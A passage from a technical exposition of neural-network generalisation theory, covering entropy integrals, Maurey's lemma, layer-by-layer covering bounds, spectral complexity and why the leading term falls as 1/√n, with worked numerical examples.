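The margin bound needs the entropy of the ramp losses, while a network cover concerns score vectors. The loss has Lipschitz constant 2/γ in the scores, so a cover of the scores at radius γu/2 gives a cover of the losses at radius u. If the scores have entropy K²/u², the losses have entropy C²/u² with C = 2K/γ. Substituting the optimised integral into the margin bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every network f in the class,

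Pr[ f gives the wrong class ] ≤ (training ramp loss of f) + (24C/√n)·(1 + ln(√n/(6C))) + 3√( ln(2/δ)/(2n) ),

provided that 3C/√n < 1/2. The constants are large enough to matter. Both bounds on the complexity depend on n and C only through n/C², so a single table covers every case:

| n/C² | One-scale bound on Rad | Chaining bound on Rad |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.238 | 0.458 |
| 10⁶ | 0.075 | 0.073 |
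| 10⁸ | 0.024 | 0.010 |

When n/C² is below about a million, using one cover gives a smaller bound than chaining, despite its worse rate. The doubled complexity term drops below 1 at n = 512·C² with one cover, but only at about 7,800·C² with chaining. A better rate is therefore weak evidence that a bound is useful at a given sample size.

Thresholds on the real line are a more extreme example. On 10,000 distinct points they produce 10,001 patterns, and the complexity is about 0.008. Massart's lemma, applied to all the patterns, bounds it by 0.043, and the entropy integral bounds it by about 0.095. The entropy integral has the correct rate of 1/√n, while Massart's lemma has an extra factor of √(ln n), but with these constants the entropy integral gives the smaller bound only beyond 10¹⁹ points.

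### Whether the logarithm is necessary

For linear functions, the factor ln n comes from the covering method. Let the weight vector w have norm at most a and the inputs have Euclidean norm at most B. The largest signed sum over the class is exactly a times the Euclidean length of s₁x₁ + ⋯ + sₙxₙ. The expected square of that length is the sum of the squared input norms, because the cross terms average to zero. Hence Rad ≤ aB/√n, which Telgarsky notes is tight up to constants. For a = B = 1 and n = d = 10,000, this bound equals 0.01. The covering argument starts from entropy of about ln(2d)/u², so C ≈ 3.1, and the entropy integral gives about 1.0. That is a hundred times larger, and it is trivial for functions with values in [−1, 1], whose Rademacher complexity is at most 1 anyway.

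Bartlett and colleagues nevertheless chose covering numbers for networks because covering whole score vectors avoids any explicit dependence on the number of classes, k. Earlier analyses handled the k class scores one at a time, which added a factor of √k to the bound.

The power of n, by contrast, is not an artefact. Sudakov's lower bound, in the form that Rakhlin gives, is

Rad ≥ (c/√(ln n)) · max over u of u·√(ln N(u)/n),

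for a universal constant c. If the entropy really is of order C²/u² at some radius, the right-hand side is of order C/√(n·ln n). No other way of bounding the complexity of the whole class can then beat 1/√n by more than logarithms. Faster rates require restricting attention to functions near the best one, a technique called localisation.

The term 4τ can also be improved. Some classes have small covers only above a certain radius, so τ cannot go to zero and 4τ remains however many examples there are. If the radii in the chain shrink towards a floor α instead of 0, each approximation stays about α away from v, so successive approximations may differ by 2α and their differences stop shrinking. Alon and colleagues align the covers so that successive approximations get closer together. For a class of fat-shattering dimension d at scale γ (here not the margin), this brings the error down to γ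 + ε with order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. Earlier results had either a constant multiple of γ in the error or extra logarithms in the number of examples.

### Machine-checked proofs

Sonoda and colleagues have proved both halves of the argument in Lean 4. One of their theorems bounds the largest absolute gap between sample average and expectation over a class of functions with values between −b and b. The probability that this gap exceeds twice the expected Rademacher complexity by t or more is at most exp(−t²n/(2b²)). The proof combines the symmetry argument with McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to functions that change little when one input changes. Here, replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 2b/n. The margin bound above has a larger confidence term because it uses the complexity on the observed sample, while this theorem uses the complexity averaged over samples.

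The other theorem is the normalised entropy integral bound, 4ε + (12/√n) times the integral from ε to c/2, where c bounds the norm of every function on the sample. Its proof follows the steps above, from halving the radii to comparing the sum with an integral.

Formalising the argument brought out conditions that written proofs tend to leave implicit:

- **Measurability.** The largest value over uncountably many functions need not have a well-defined expectation. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the probability bound for countable classes. They then extend it to classes indexed by a separable space, which has a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point. The extension also requires first countability (a mild condition on the topology), a uniform bound on the functions, and continuity in the index at each input. Ramp losses of ReLU networks, indexed by their weights, meet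 all these conditions.
- **Total boundedness.** The class must have a finite cover at every radius. On a finite sample this already follows from the bound c, because a bounded set in n-dimensional space has finite covers, but the Lean theorem takes it as a separate hypothesis.
- **The cut-off.** The theorem requires 0 < ε < c/2. The choice τ = 0 for classes with D parameters is therefore a limit of the theorem, not a direct case of it.
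- **Absolute values.** Chaining bounds the largest signed sum, while the probability bound uses a complexity with absolute values. To join the two, one can apply chaining to the class together with its negatives, which at most doubles each cover and adds ln 2 to the entropy.

None of these conditions changes the rate or the constants 4 and 12. The development includes bounds for linear predictors but not for networks. Sonoda and colleagues leave covering numbers for common model classes, and the rule for passing from scores to Lipschitz losses, for future work.

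Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, give a separate Lean 4 proof of Dudley's theorem for sub-Gaussian processes, which are families of random variables, such as signed sums, whose differences have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They planned the proofs and an AI agent, Claude Code, wrote them, in about 500 hours of supervised work and 30,000 lines of code. Their theorem assumes total boundedness, continuous sample paths and a finite entropy integral. An entropy bound of C²/u² at every radius does not guarantee a finite integral, so the version with a cut-off suits spectral-norm bounds better. They criticise the earlier formalisation for controlling the whole class at once, which gives loose rates, and build tools for localisation instead.

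## Covering a network layer by layer

The entropy integral turns an entropy of C²/u² into a margin bound that falls as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Bartlett and colleagues prove an entropy bound of this form for networks in which each weight matrix Aᵢ has spectral norm at most sᵢ and its transpose has (2,1) norm at most bᵢ. They cover the set of score matrices that these networks produce on a fixed sample, with one column per input, and measure the distance between two matrices by the unnormalised Frobenius norm of their difference.

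The spectral limits bound the network's Lipschitz constant, but the class of functions with that Lipschitz constant is far too large. Telgarsky bounds the entropy of all Lipschitz functions of d input coordinates. With Lipschitz constant 1, inputs and outputs between −1 and 1, and a sup-norm radius of 0.1 over the domain, his bound is 44^d · ln 20, which exceeds 10¹⁶ at d = 10. The bound for networks avoids this exponential growth because each layer is a matrix of limited norm, and the set of such matrices has a small cover.

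### Maurey's lemma

Suppose a vector U is a weighted sum α₁V₁ + ⋯ + α_N V_N of N fixed vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to β. Maurey's lemma says how well a short list of the Vᵢ can reproduce U. For every whole number k there is a list of k of them, repeats allowed, such that β times the average of the list lies within

β · max‖Vᵢ‖ / √k

of U. The proof draws the list at random.

1. Draw k vectors independently, choosing Vᵢ with probability αᵢ/β each time, and multiply each by β. Call the results Z₁, …, Z_k. Each has expectation (α₁/β)·βV₁ + ⋯ + (α_N/β)·βV_N = U.
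2. The expected squared distance between U and the average of the Z's is 1/k times that for a single draw, because the cross terms between independent draws average to zero. For a single draw, E‖Z₁ − U‖² = E‖Z₁‖² − ‖U‖² ≤ β² · max‖Vᵢ‖².
3. A random quantity cannot always exceed its expectation. At least one list therefore has a squared distance of at most β² · max‖Vᵢ‖²/k.

The error does not depend on N, the number of vectors to choose from. With β = 1 and vectors of length 1, a list of 100 draws gives an error of at most 0.1, whether N is ten or a million. N affects only the number of lists, which is at most N^k for lists of length k. So at most N^k points cover every weighted sum with total weight β, and the entropy is at most k·ln N. An error of ε takes about β² · max‖Vᵢ‖²/ε² draws, which is where the 1/ε² in the spectral bound comes from.

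Pisier published Maurey's previously unpublished lemma around 1980. *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023) credits Zhang's 2002 paper on linear predictors with first using the lemma to bound covering numbers. Bartlett and colleagues extend this approach from single weight vectors to whole matrices.

### Covering one layer

Lemma 3.2 of the 2017 paper covers the products XA, where X is a fixed n × d data matrix and A ranges over d × m matrices of limited norm. In a network, A is the transpose of a weight matrix. Column j of A then holds the incoming weights of neuron j, and XA lists the values of all m neurons on all n inputs, before the nonlinearity. For ‖X‖_F ≤ b and ‖A‖₂,₁ ≤ a, the lemma gives

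ln N ≤ ⌈a²b²/ε²⌉ · ln(2dm),

where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up. The proof writes XA as a weighted sum of simple matrices and applies Maurey's lemma, with the Frobenius norm as length.

1. **Pieces.** Let cᵢ be the Euclidean length of column i of X, which holds the values of input coordinate i on the whole sample. Let Tᵢⱼ be the n × m matrix that has column i of X, rescaled to length 1, as its j-th column and zeros elsewhere. Then XA is the sum of Aᵢⱼcᵢ·Tᵢⱼ over all i and j. Including the negatives −Tᵢⱼ makes every weight nonnegative and gives 2dm pieces, each of length 1.
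2. **Total weight.** For a fixed neuron j, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of |Aᵢⱼ|cᵢ over i by the length of column j of A times ‖X‖_F. Summing over the neurons gives at most ‖A‖₂,₁·‖X‖_F ≤ ab.
3. **Padding.** The total may be less than ab, but every A must use the same multiplier if the cover is to be a single fixed set. Yang (2019), in *ECE543 Project Paper*, a course report that works through the 2017 proof, adds equal weight to one piece and its negative until the total is exactly ab. The two additions cancel, so the sum is still XA.
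4. **Drawing.** Maurey's lemma with β = ab gives an error of at most ab/√k. Taking k = ⌈a²b²/ε²⌉ brings it down to ε, and there are at most (2dm)^k lists.

Each cover member is the output of a sparse weight matrix with at most k nonzero entries. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf et al., 2022) counts the same lists in another way and also obtains a bound that is linear in the number of weights but only logarithmic in k.

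The rescaling in the first step determines which norm of A appears. Without the rescaling, as Yang notes, the same argument gives the sum of the absolute values of A's entries times the length of the longest column of X. The preprint of the 2017 paper used this sum in its spectral complexity. The published version replaced it with the (2,1) norm, which is never larger and can be smaller by a factor of up to √d.

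### Why the (2,1) norm

The general form of Lemma 3.2 allows other norms. It measures X by the p-norm of its entries, with p ≤ 2, and A by the (q,s) norm, which takes the q-norm of each column and then the s-norm of the results. The exponents satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1 and 1/r + 1/s = 1, and the bound is

ln N ≤ ⌈a²b²m^(2/r)/ε²⌉ · ln(2dm).

With p = q = 2, choosing s = 1 gives the (2,1) norm and makes r infinite, so the factor m^(2/r) equals 1. Choosing s = 2 gives the Frobenius norm and r = 2, so the bound has an extra factor of m, the number of neurons in the layer.

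The factor m cannot be removed for the Frobenius norm. Bartlett and colleagues point to the case where X is the identity matrix, and a volume comparison shows why the factor is needed there. Let d = m = 1,000 and let A range over all matrices with Frobenius norm at most a. These matrices form a ball in a million dimensions, so covering them at radius a/2 takes at least 2^1,000,000 members, an entropy of at least 693,000. Without the factor m, the formula would give only 4 · 1,000 · ln(2,000,000) ≈ 58,000, which is below this lower bound. The lower bound does not apply to the (2,1) norm because the matrices with ‖A‖₂,₁ ≤ a fill only a tiny part of the ball.

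Covering the neurons one at a time shows where the factor comes from. Suppose neuron j has incoming weights of length aⱼ, and each neuron gets the same radius, ε/√m, so that the squared errors add up to ε². Neuron j then needs about aⱼ²b²m/ε² draws, for a total of m·‖A‖_F²·b²/ε². Larger radii for neurons with larger weights would reduce the total, but the best radii differ between matrices in the class. Drawing for the whole matrix at once solves this problem because the pieces that belong to neuron j come up with probability at most about aⱼ/a, so neurons with small weights receive few draws.

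The (2,1) norm improves the bound only when the neurons' incoming weight vectors differ in length. If all m vectors have the same length, the (2,1) norm is √m times the Frobenius norm, so the two versions of the bound coincide, with the dimension now inside the norm instead of in a separate factor.

### From one layer to a network

The inputs to the second layer depend on the first layer's weights, so a single cover of the second layer on fixed data is not enough. Lemma A.7 of the 2017 paper therefore builds a tree of covers. The construction starts with a cover of the first layer on the data matrix. For each member of that cover, it computes the layer's output and covers the second layer on that output, and so on up to layer L.

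Let Gᵢ be the matrix of outputs of layer i in the network to be approximated, with G₀ = Xᵀ, and let Ĝᵢ be the corresponding output along a branch of the tree. At layer i, the cover built on Ĝᵢ₋₁ supplies a matrix Âᵢ whose product with Ĝᵢ₋₁ is within εᵢ of AᵢĜᵢ₋₁. To compare Gᵢ = σᵢ(AᵢGᵢ₋₁) with Ĝᵢ = σᵢ(ÂᵢĜᵢ₋₁), add and subtract AᵢĜᵢ₋₁:

‖Gᵢ − Ĝᵢ‖_F ≤ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ(Gᵢ₋₁ − Ĝᵢ₋₁)‖_F + ρᵢ‖(Aᵢ − Âᵢ)Ĝᵢ₋₁‖_F
≤ ρᵢsᵢ‖Gᵢ₋₁ − Ĝᵢ₋₁‖_F + ρᵢεᵢ.

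The layer stretches the error it inherits by at most ρᵢsᵢ and adds a new error of at most ρᵢεᵢ. With three ReLU layers of spectral norm 2 and a new error of 0.1 at each, the total error is 0.1 after the first layer, 0.3 after the second and 0.7 after the third. In general, the error at the output is at most

τ = the sum over i of εᵢ · ρᵢ · (ρᵢ₊₁sᵢ₊₁ ⋯ ρ_L s_L).

An error in an early layer passes through more matrices, so when the spectral norms exceed 1, early layers need finer covers to contribute the same error to the output.

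The sizes of the covers multiply. If the first layer's cover has 1,000 members and each cover of the second layer has at most 2,000, the tree has at most two million branches. The entropies therefore add:

ln N(τ) ≤ ln N₁ + ln N₂ + ⋯ + ln N_L,

where Nᵢ is the size of the largest cover that layer i needs on any possible input from the layers below. By the same stretching argument, that input has Frobenius norm at most ‖X‖_F · ρ₁s₁ ⋯ ρᵢ₋₁sᵢ₋₁. Lemma 3.2 then gives, apart from rounding,

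ln Nᵢ ≤ bᵢ² · ‖X‖_F² · (ρ₁s₁ ⋯ ρᵢ₋₁sᵢ₋₁)² · ln(2W²) / εᵢ².

At every layer, the induction assumes that the lower layers enlarge the data, and the upper layers stretch every error, as much as their spectral norms allow. Telgarsky remarks that the bound is loose partly because the proof does not coordinate the behaviour of the layers.

### Keeping the cover inside the class

The bound on ‖Ĝᵢ₋₁‖_F assumes that the matrices Âⱼ in the tree also have spectral norm at most sⱼ. This holds if each layer's cover is internal, or proper, as the 2017 paper requires, but Maurey's lemma does not guarantee such a cover. Suppose X has two columns, of lengths 3 and 4, so that ‖X‖_F = 5, and the layer has one neuron whose weight vector has length at most 1. A single draw of the first column gives the weight vector (5/3, 0), whose length exceeds 1. Yang calls the set built from these draws a proper cover, but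 this example shows that it need not be one.

Nong and Ledent note the same difficulty in their covers for sparse networks and fix it by converting external covers to internal ones at half the radius. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) uses the same conversion for the weight matrices of transformers. Halving the radius multiplies each layer's entropy bound by 4. For ordinary feedforward networks, the whole-network covering bound of Graf and colleagues is four times the 2017 bound, apart from rounding.

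If εᵢ is at least bᵢ times the norm of the layer's input, the zero matrix alone covers the layer, and the layer's entropy is zero. Otherwise the number of draws is more than 1 before rounding, and rounding up at most doubles it. The two corrections together raise the bound by at most a factor of 5. Neither changes how the bound depends on n, the norms or the radius, and the formulas below omit both, as the 2017 paper does.

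### Dividing the error among the layers

The radii ε₁, …, ε_L are still free. The aim is to make the total entropy as small as possible while keeping the output error τ at a chosen value ε. Let αᵢ be the share of the final error that comes from layer i, so that the shares add up to 1 and

εᵢ = αᵢ · ε / (ρᵢ · ρᵢ₊₁sᵢ₊₁ ⋯ ρ_L s_L).

Substituting this into the entropy of layer i brings together the stretching below the layer and the stretching above it. Between them they contain every ρⱼ and every sⱼ except sᵢ. Write P for the full product ρ₁s₁ ⋯ ρ_L s_L and rᵢ for the ratio bᵢ/sᵢ. Then

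ln Nᵢ ≤ ‖X‖_F² · P² · ln(2W²)/ε² · (rᵢ²/αᵢ²).

Only the last factor depends on the shares, which leaves a small optimisation problem: minimise r₁²/α₁² + ⋯ + r_L²/α_L² subject to α₁ + ⋯ + α_L = 1. Telgarsky says that the radii come from solving a Lagrangian but leaves the calculation out. It is short. At the minimum, moving a little error from one layer to another must not change the total, so the derivative 2rᵢ²/αᵢ³ has the same value for every layer. Hence αᵢ³ is proportional to rᵢ², and

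αᵢ = rᵢ^(2/3) / S, where S = r₁^(2/3) + ⋯ + r_L^(2/3).

Each term rᵢ²/αᵢ² equals S² · rᵢ^(2/3), and the terms add up to S³. The exponent 2/3 comes from taking the cube root of rᵢ². The exponent 3 comes from two factors of S from the shares and one from the sum. Both exponents follow from the 1/ε² in Maurey's lemma. If each layer's entropy were proportional to (rᵢ/αᵢ)^p instead, the same calculation would give the exponents p/(p + 1) and p + 1.

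Layers with a large ratio bᵢ/sᵢ are harder to cover, so the optimal solution gives them a larger share of the error. For two layers with ratios 1 and 8, the best shares are 1/5 and 4/5, and the sum is 25 + 100 = 125. Equal shares would give 4 + 256 = 260. For L layers, equal shares give L² · (r₁² + ⋯ + r_L²). This matches the optimum when all the ratios are equal, and can be up to L² times the optimum when one ratio is much larger than the others.

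Yang argues that the 2017 choice of norms is the only workable one for this method. Chaining uses Massart's lemma, which measures vectors by their l2 norm, so errors in the tree must also be measured in l2. As it passes through each layer, an l2 error grows by a factor of that layer's spectral norm. To collect these factors into the single product P, the size of the data must grow by them too, which leads to the Frobenius norm for X and to p = q = 2 in Lemma 3.2. The remaining choice, s = 1, removes the power of m.

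### The covering bound for the whole network

Adding up the layers gives Theorem 3.3 of the 2017 paper in its simplest form:

ln N(ε) ≤ (‖X‖_F² · ln(2W²)/ε²) · (ρ₁s₁ ⋯ ρ_L s_L)² · ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + ⋯ + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )³.

Suppose two ReLU layers have spectral norms at most 1 and (2,1) norms at most 10. Let W = 1,000, and suppose the sample has n = 10,000 inputs of Euclidean norm 1, so that ‖X‖_F² = 10,000. At the unnormalised radius ε = 10, the factors are as follows.

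| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| ‖X‖_F²/ε² | 10,000/100 = 100 |
| ln(2W²) | ln(2,000,000) ≈ 14.5 |
| (ρ₁s₁ρ₂s₂)² | 1 |
| (10^(2/3) + 10^(2/3))³ | 8 · 100 = 800 |
| Entropy bound | about 1.16 million |

Calculating layer by layer gives the same total entropy, 1.16 million. The two layers are equally hard to cover, so each gets half the error, a radius of 5. Each layer then takes 10² · 10,000/25 = 40,000 draws with two million options per draw, so its entropy is about 580,000. With internal covers throughout, the total would be 4.64 million.

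An unnormalised radius of 10 is a normalised radius of 0.1 here. At a normalised radius u, the entropy bound is about 11,600/u² for any number of unit-length inputs. With margin γ = 1, the entropy of the ramp losses is four times as large. The complexity term in the margin bound then falls below 1 only after about 24 million examples if we use the one-cover bound on Rademacher complexity, or about 360 million if we use the entropy integral.

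The example also uses favourable norms. A layer has spectral norm 1 and (2,1) norm 10 if, for instance, ten of its neurons have orthogonal weight vectors of length 1 and the other 990 have only zero weights. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent Gaussian entries, rescaled to spectral norm 1, has rows of length about 1/2, so its transpose has a (2,1) norm of about 500. With two such layers, the entropy bound would be 2,500 times larger, or about 2.9 billion.

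Replacing the limits with the norms of one particular network gives its spectral complexity:

R_A = (ρ₁‖A₁‖_σ ⋯ ρ_L‖A_L‖_σ) · ( (‖A₁ᵀ‖₂,₁/‖A₁‖_σ)^(2/3) + ⋯ + (‖A_Lᵀ‖₂,₁/‖A_L‖_σ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The entropy bound for a class whose limits equal these norms is ‖X‖_F² · ln(2W²) · R_A²/ε². In the example, a network that reaches both limits in both layers has R_A = √800 ≈ 28.3. Theorem 1.1, the paper's main result, bounds test error in terms of R_A. Its proof extends the bound from fixed limits to every network by taking a union bound over a grid of possible limits.

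Width and depth both affect the value of R_A, although only depth appears in its formula, as the number of layers in the sum and the product. Telgarsky notes that the ratio ‖Aᵢᵀ‖₂,₁/‖Aᵢ‖_σ lies between 1 and the width, so R_A is at least L^(3/2) times the Lipschitz product and can be as large as L^(3/2) · W times it. According to Yang, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir called the dependence on depth unavoidable. Yang disagrees, because one can move the spectral norms inside the sum and write its terms as ‖Aᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ times the spectral norms of the other layers. This rewriting does not change the value of R_A, so R_A is still at least L^(3/2) times the Lipschitz product.

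### Reference matrices

The full theorem replaces the limit on ‖Aᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ with a limit on ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁, where M₁, …, M_L are fixed reference matrices. The numerators in R_A change in the same way. The spectral-norm limit still applies to Aᵢ itself, because the whole matrix stretches the errors from earlier layers.

The proof needs only one more step. On a given input Ĝᵢ₋₁, the layer's output before the nonlinearity is

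AᵢĜᵢ₋₁ = MᵢĜᵢ₋₁ + (Aᵢ − Mᵢ)Ĝᵢ₋₁.

The first term is the same for every Aᵢ in the class, so adding it shifts all the points to be covered by the same amount and does not change how many points a cover needs. Maurey's lemma is therefore needed only to approximate the second term, whose size depends on how far the weights are from the reference.

Suppose a layer has width 1,000 and its weight matrix is the identity plus a small matrix E, with ‖Eᵀ‖₂,₁ = 10. The (2,1) norm is at least 990 if Mᵢ = 0, but 10 if Mᵢ is the identity. If every layer is like this, using the identity as the reference matrix reduces the entropy bound by a factor of about 10,000. It can also reduce the bound's dependence on depth, since the ratios in R_A may now be less than 1.

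Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the identity as the reference matrix Mᵢ for residual networks, in which each block adds its input to its output, and the zero matrix for AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Another common choice is the random initial weights, which makes the bound depend on how far training moved the weights. The reference matrices must be chosen before the sample is drawn. If they could be set equal to the trained weights, the complexity term would be zero even for a network that had memorised random labels.

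### Convolutions and skip connections

Graf and colleagues separate the induction from the particular form of the layers. They start from two rules for covering numbers:

- **Composition.** Let the functions g have Lipschitz constant at most c. If a cover of the functions f has radius ε_f, and for each of its members a cover of the functions g on that member's outputs has radius ε_g, the combinations cover the compositions g(f(x)) at radius ε_g + c·ε_f. The number of members is at most the size of the first cover times the largest size among the second covers.
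- **Addition.** For sums of functions f₁ + f₂, the radii of the two covers add and their sizes multiply.

Applying the composition rule at each layer gives the induction of Bartlett and colleagues. The addition rule extends it to skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Nong and Ledent use the same induction but measure distance as the largest Euclidean error at any sample point. The error bound is still multiplied by ρᵢsᵢ and then increased by ρᵢεᵢ at each layer.

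A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, is also linear, so Lemma 3.2 applies to it. But the resulting bound is loose, because the full weight matrix repeats each filter once per position and every copy adds to the (2,1) norm. Graf and colleagues instead apply Maurey's lemma directly to the filter weights, with a (2,1) norm that adds up the lengths of the weight vectors across input channels. For a 32 × 32 image and 3 × 3 filters, the (2,1) norm of the transposed full matrix is at least 1,024/3 ≈ 341 times as large as their norm. Since the entropy bound scales with the square of the norm, using their norm reduces it by a factor of at least 116,000 for one such layer. The logarithm is also smaller, because it depends only on the number of distinct weights.

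### Older layerwise arguments

Bartlett's 1996 analysis of two-layer networks with large margins inspired the 2017 paper's induction over layers, according to that paper. Bartlett's analysis measures inputs by their largest coordinate and each layer by the largest sum of absolute incoming weights of any neuron. Anthony and Bartlett's 1999 textbook, *Neural Network Learning*, extends the approach to covering numbers for deeper networks, and its proof already splits the error into an inherited part and a new part.

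The textbook proof works neuron by neuron, so it cannot use a norm of the whole weight matrix, such as the (2,1) norm. It also covers the weights themselves, which makes the entropy proportional to the number of parameters. Bartlett and colleagues cover each layer as a single matrix, and they cover only its outputs on the sample. They pass a cover of the outputs from layer to layer, a technique they compare to proofs of VC dimension bounds for neural networks in the same textbook. With these changes and Maurey's lemma, the number of weights appears explicitly only in the factor ln(2W²). For two layers with a million weights each, that factor is 14.5, whereas a bound proportional to the number of parameters would have a factor of two million.

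## The factor 1/n in the spectral bound

Substituting the covering bound for whole networks into the entropy integral gives the generalisation bound of Bartlett and colleagues. Its leading term is ‖X‖_F · R_A/(γn), up to constants and logarithms. This term falls as 1/√n rather than 1/n because the norm of the data matrix, ‖X‖_F, grows as √n.

### The bound for fixed limits

Fix limits on the layers' spectral and (2,1) norms, and let R_A be the spectral complexity computed from those limits. At unnormalised radius ε, the score matrices have entropy at most ‖X‖_F² · ln(2W²) · R_A²/ε². Passing from scores to ramp losses multiplies this bound by 4/γ², which gives V²/ε² with

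V = 2‖X‖_F · √(ln(2W²)) · R_A/γ.

The unnormalised entropy integral then gives

Rad ≤ 4α/√n + (12/n) · ∫ (V/ε) dε = 4α/√n + (12V/n) · ln(√n/α), with ε running from α to √n.

Bartlett and colleagues choose α = 1/n, which makes the logarithm 1.5 · ln n and the first term 4/n^1.5. The margin bound doubles the complexity. Lemma A.8 of the paper also rounds 8/n^1.5 up to 8/n and replaces √(ln(2W²)) with ln(2W), which is larger for W ≥ 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network within the limits then satisfies

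Pr[ wrong class ] ≤ (training ramp loss) + 8/n + 72 · ‖X‖_F · ln(2W) · ln n · R_A/(γn) + 3√( ln(1/δ)/(2n) ).

The last logarithm should be ln(2/δ), as in the margin bound. The constant 72 is the product of 2 from the margin bound, 2 from the slope of the ramp loss, 12 from the entropy integral and 3/2 from the logarithm of n^1.5. In the paper's lemma, B is a limit on the data norm, set in advance. Elsewhere in the literature, and in the formulas here, B bounds the norm of a single input.

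The lemma is useful for its rate and its dependence on the norms, but its constant and logarithms are too large for its numerical value to be useful. In the earlier example of two ReLU layers of width 1,000, R_A is about 28.3. With 10,000 inputs of length 1 and γ = 1, the shorthand ‖X‖_F · R_A/(γn) equals 0.28. The remaining factors multiply it by 72 · 7.6 · 9.2 ≈ 5,040, so the lemma's leading term is about 1,430. It drops below 1 only at about 160 billion examples. Keeping √(ln(2W²)) and choosing the best α reduces this to about 570 million, and also stopping the integral at √n/2 instead of √n reduces it to the earlier figure of 360 million.

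### From fixed limits to every network

Training does not respect limits that someone wrote down beforehand. Theorem 1.1 therefore holds for all networks and all margins γ > 0 at once:

Pr[ wrong class ] ≤ (training ramp loss) + Õ( ‖X‖_F · R_A · ln W/(γn) + √( ln(1/δ)/n ) ).

R_A depends on the network's weights, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Because the theorem covers every γ, we can choose γ after training.

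The proof applies Lemma A.8 to a grid of possible limits. The limits on the spectral and (2,1) norms increase in steps of 1/L, the limit on the data norm increases in steps of 1, and the limit on 1/γ doubles at each step. The proof assigns each cell of the grid a share of the failure probability δ. For a norm in the k-th step, the share is multiplied by 1/(k(k + 1)). These factors sum to 1 over all k, so the total failure probability is still δ.

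Rounding a network's norms up to the next grid step enlarges the leading term. If every spectral norm is at least 1, rounding multiplies the product of any L − 1 of them by at most (1 + 1/L)^(L−1), which is less than e. The relative increase can be larger if a layer has a very small spectral norm. With L = 2, for example, a norm of 0.01 can rise to 0.51. In a ReLU network, one can avoid this by multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing another by it, which leaves the function unchanged. Bartlett and colleagues mention this rebalancing but leave it out because it complicates the comparison with nonzero reference matrices.

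The other drawback is that the confidence term gains two logarithms per layer, one for each norm. For the two-layer example with δ = 0.01, it rises from about 0.05 to about 0.14, and the leading term roughly triples. With more layers, the added part of the confidence term grows roughly as √(L/n), up to logarithms.

### Why this is a 1/√n rate

The squared Frobenius norm of X is the sum of the n squared input norms. Let B̄ be the root mean square of the input norms, √( (‖x₁‖² + ⋯ + ‖xₙ‖²)/n ). Then ‖X‖_F = √n · B̄ exactly, and

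‖X‖_F · R_A/(γn) = B̄ · R_A/(γ√n).

For inputs of length 1 and R_A/γ = 10, the term behaves as follows.

| n | ‖X‖_F | ‖X‖_F · R_A/(γn) | Value if ‖X‖_F stayed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Without the factor ln n in the explicit bound, quadrupling the data would halve the term. Including ln n makes the improvement slightly smaller. When n grows from 10,000 to 40,000 examples, ln n rises from 9.2 to 10.6, so the full leading term falls to about 58% of its value at 10,000.

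Later papers usually write the bound with 1/√n. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, restate it with the largest input norm B in the numerator and √n in the denominator. Ledent and colleagues, and Nong and Ledent, also use 1/√n. Golowich and colleagues give their own Frobenius-norm bound in both forms, first with (1/n) · √(‖x₁‖² + ⋯ + ‖xₙ‖²) and then with B/√n.

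The two forms have the same rate, but the one with ‖X‖_F can be smaller. If 1% of the inputs have length 10 and the rest have length 1, then B = 10 and B̄ ≈ 1.4, so the form with B is about seven times larger. Telgarsky makes the same replacement in a bound for logistic regression and describes it as a step from the average case to the worst case.

Rescaling the inputs does not produce a faster rate. Dividing every input by √n keeps ‖X‖_F bounded, but in a ReLU network without bias terms it also divides the scores by √n. The margins shrink by the same factor, so ‖X‖_F/γ does not change.

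If inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution with finite expected squared norm, B̄ settles near a constant. If the expected squared norm is infinite, the leading term falls more slowly than 1/√n. For example, if the probability that an input has norm greater than t falls as t^(−1.5), the sum of squares grows roughly as n^(4/3), ‖X‖_F grows as n^(2/3), and the leading term falls only as n^(−1/3).

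### Where each √n enters

Powers of √n appear in the derivation in the distance, the upper limit of the integral and the data norm. Their positions depend on the convention for the distance.

| Step | Unnormalised l2 | Normalised l2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data norm in the entropy | ‖X‖_F = √n · B̄ | ‖X‖_F/√n = B̄ |
| Factor before the integral | 12/n | 12/√n |
| Upper limit of the integral | √n | 1 |
| Leading term, without logarithms | √n · B̄ · R_A/(γn) | B̄ · R_A/(γ√n) |

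Both columns give the same result. Taking one entry from each column gives a wrong rate, and so does mistaking the norm of the data matrix for the norm of one input. For unit inputs and R_A/γ = 10, these mistakes have the following effects, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Slip | n = 10,000 | n = 40,000 | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1/√n |
| Reading B in Lemma A.8 as the norm of one input | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 1/n |
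| Normalised entropy with the factor 12/n | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 1/n |
| Unnormalised entropy with the factor 12/√n | 10 | 10 | none |

The √n in the upper limit matters much less because it ends up inside a logarithm. Mistakenly using 1 instead, with α = 1/n, changes 1.5 · ln n to ln n and the constant from 72 to 48, but does not change the rate.

Linear functions are a quick check on any formula of this kind. If the n inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, their sum has length √n whatever signs they are given, so the class of linear functions with weight norm at most 1 has Rademacher complexity exactly 1/√n. A formula that gives a constant times (ln n)/n for this class is therefore wrong for large enough n.

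### The confidence term

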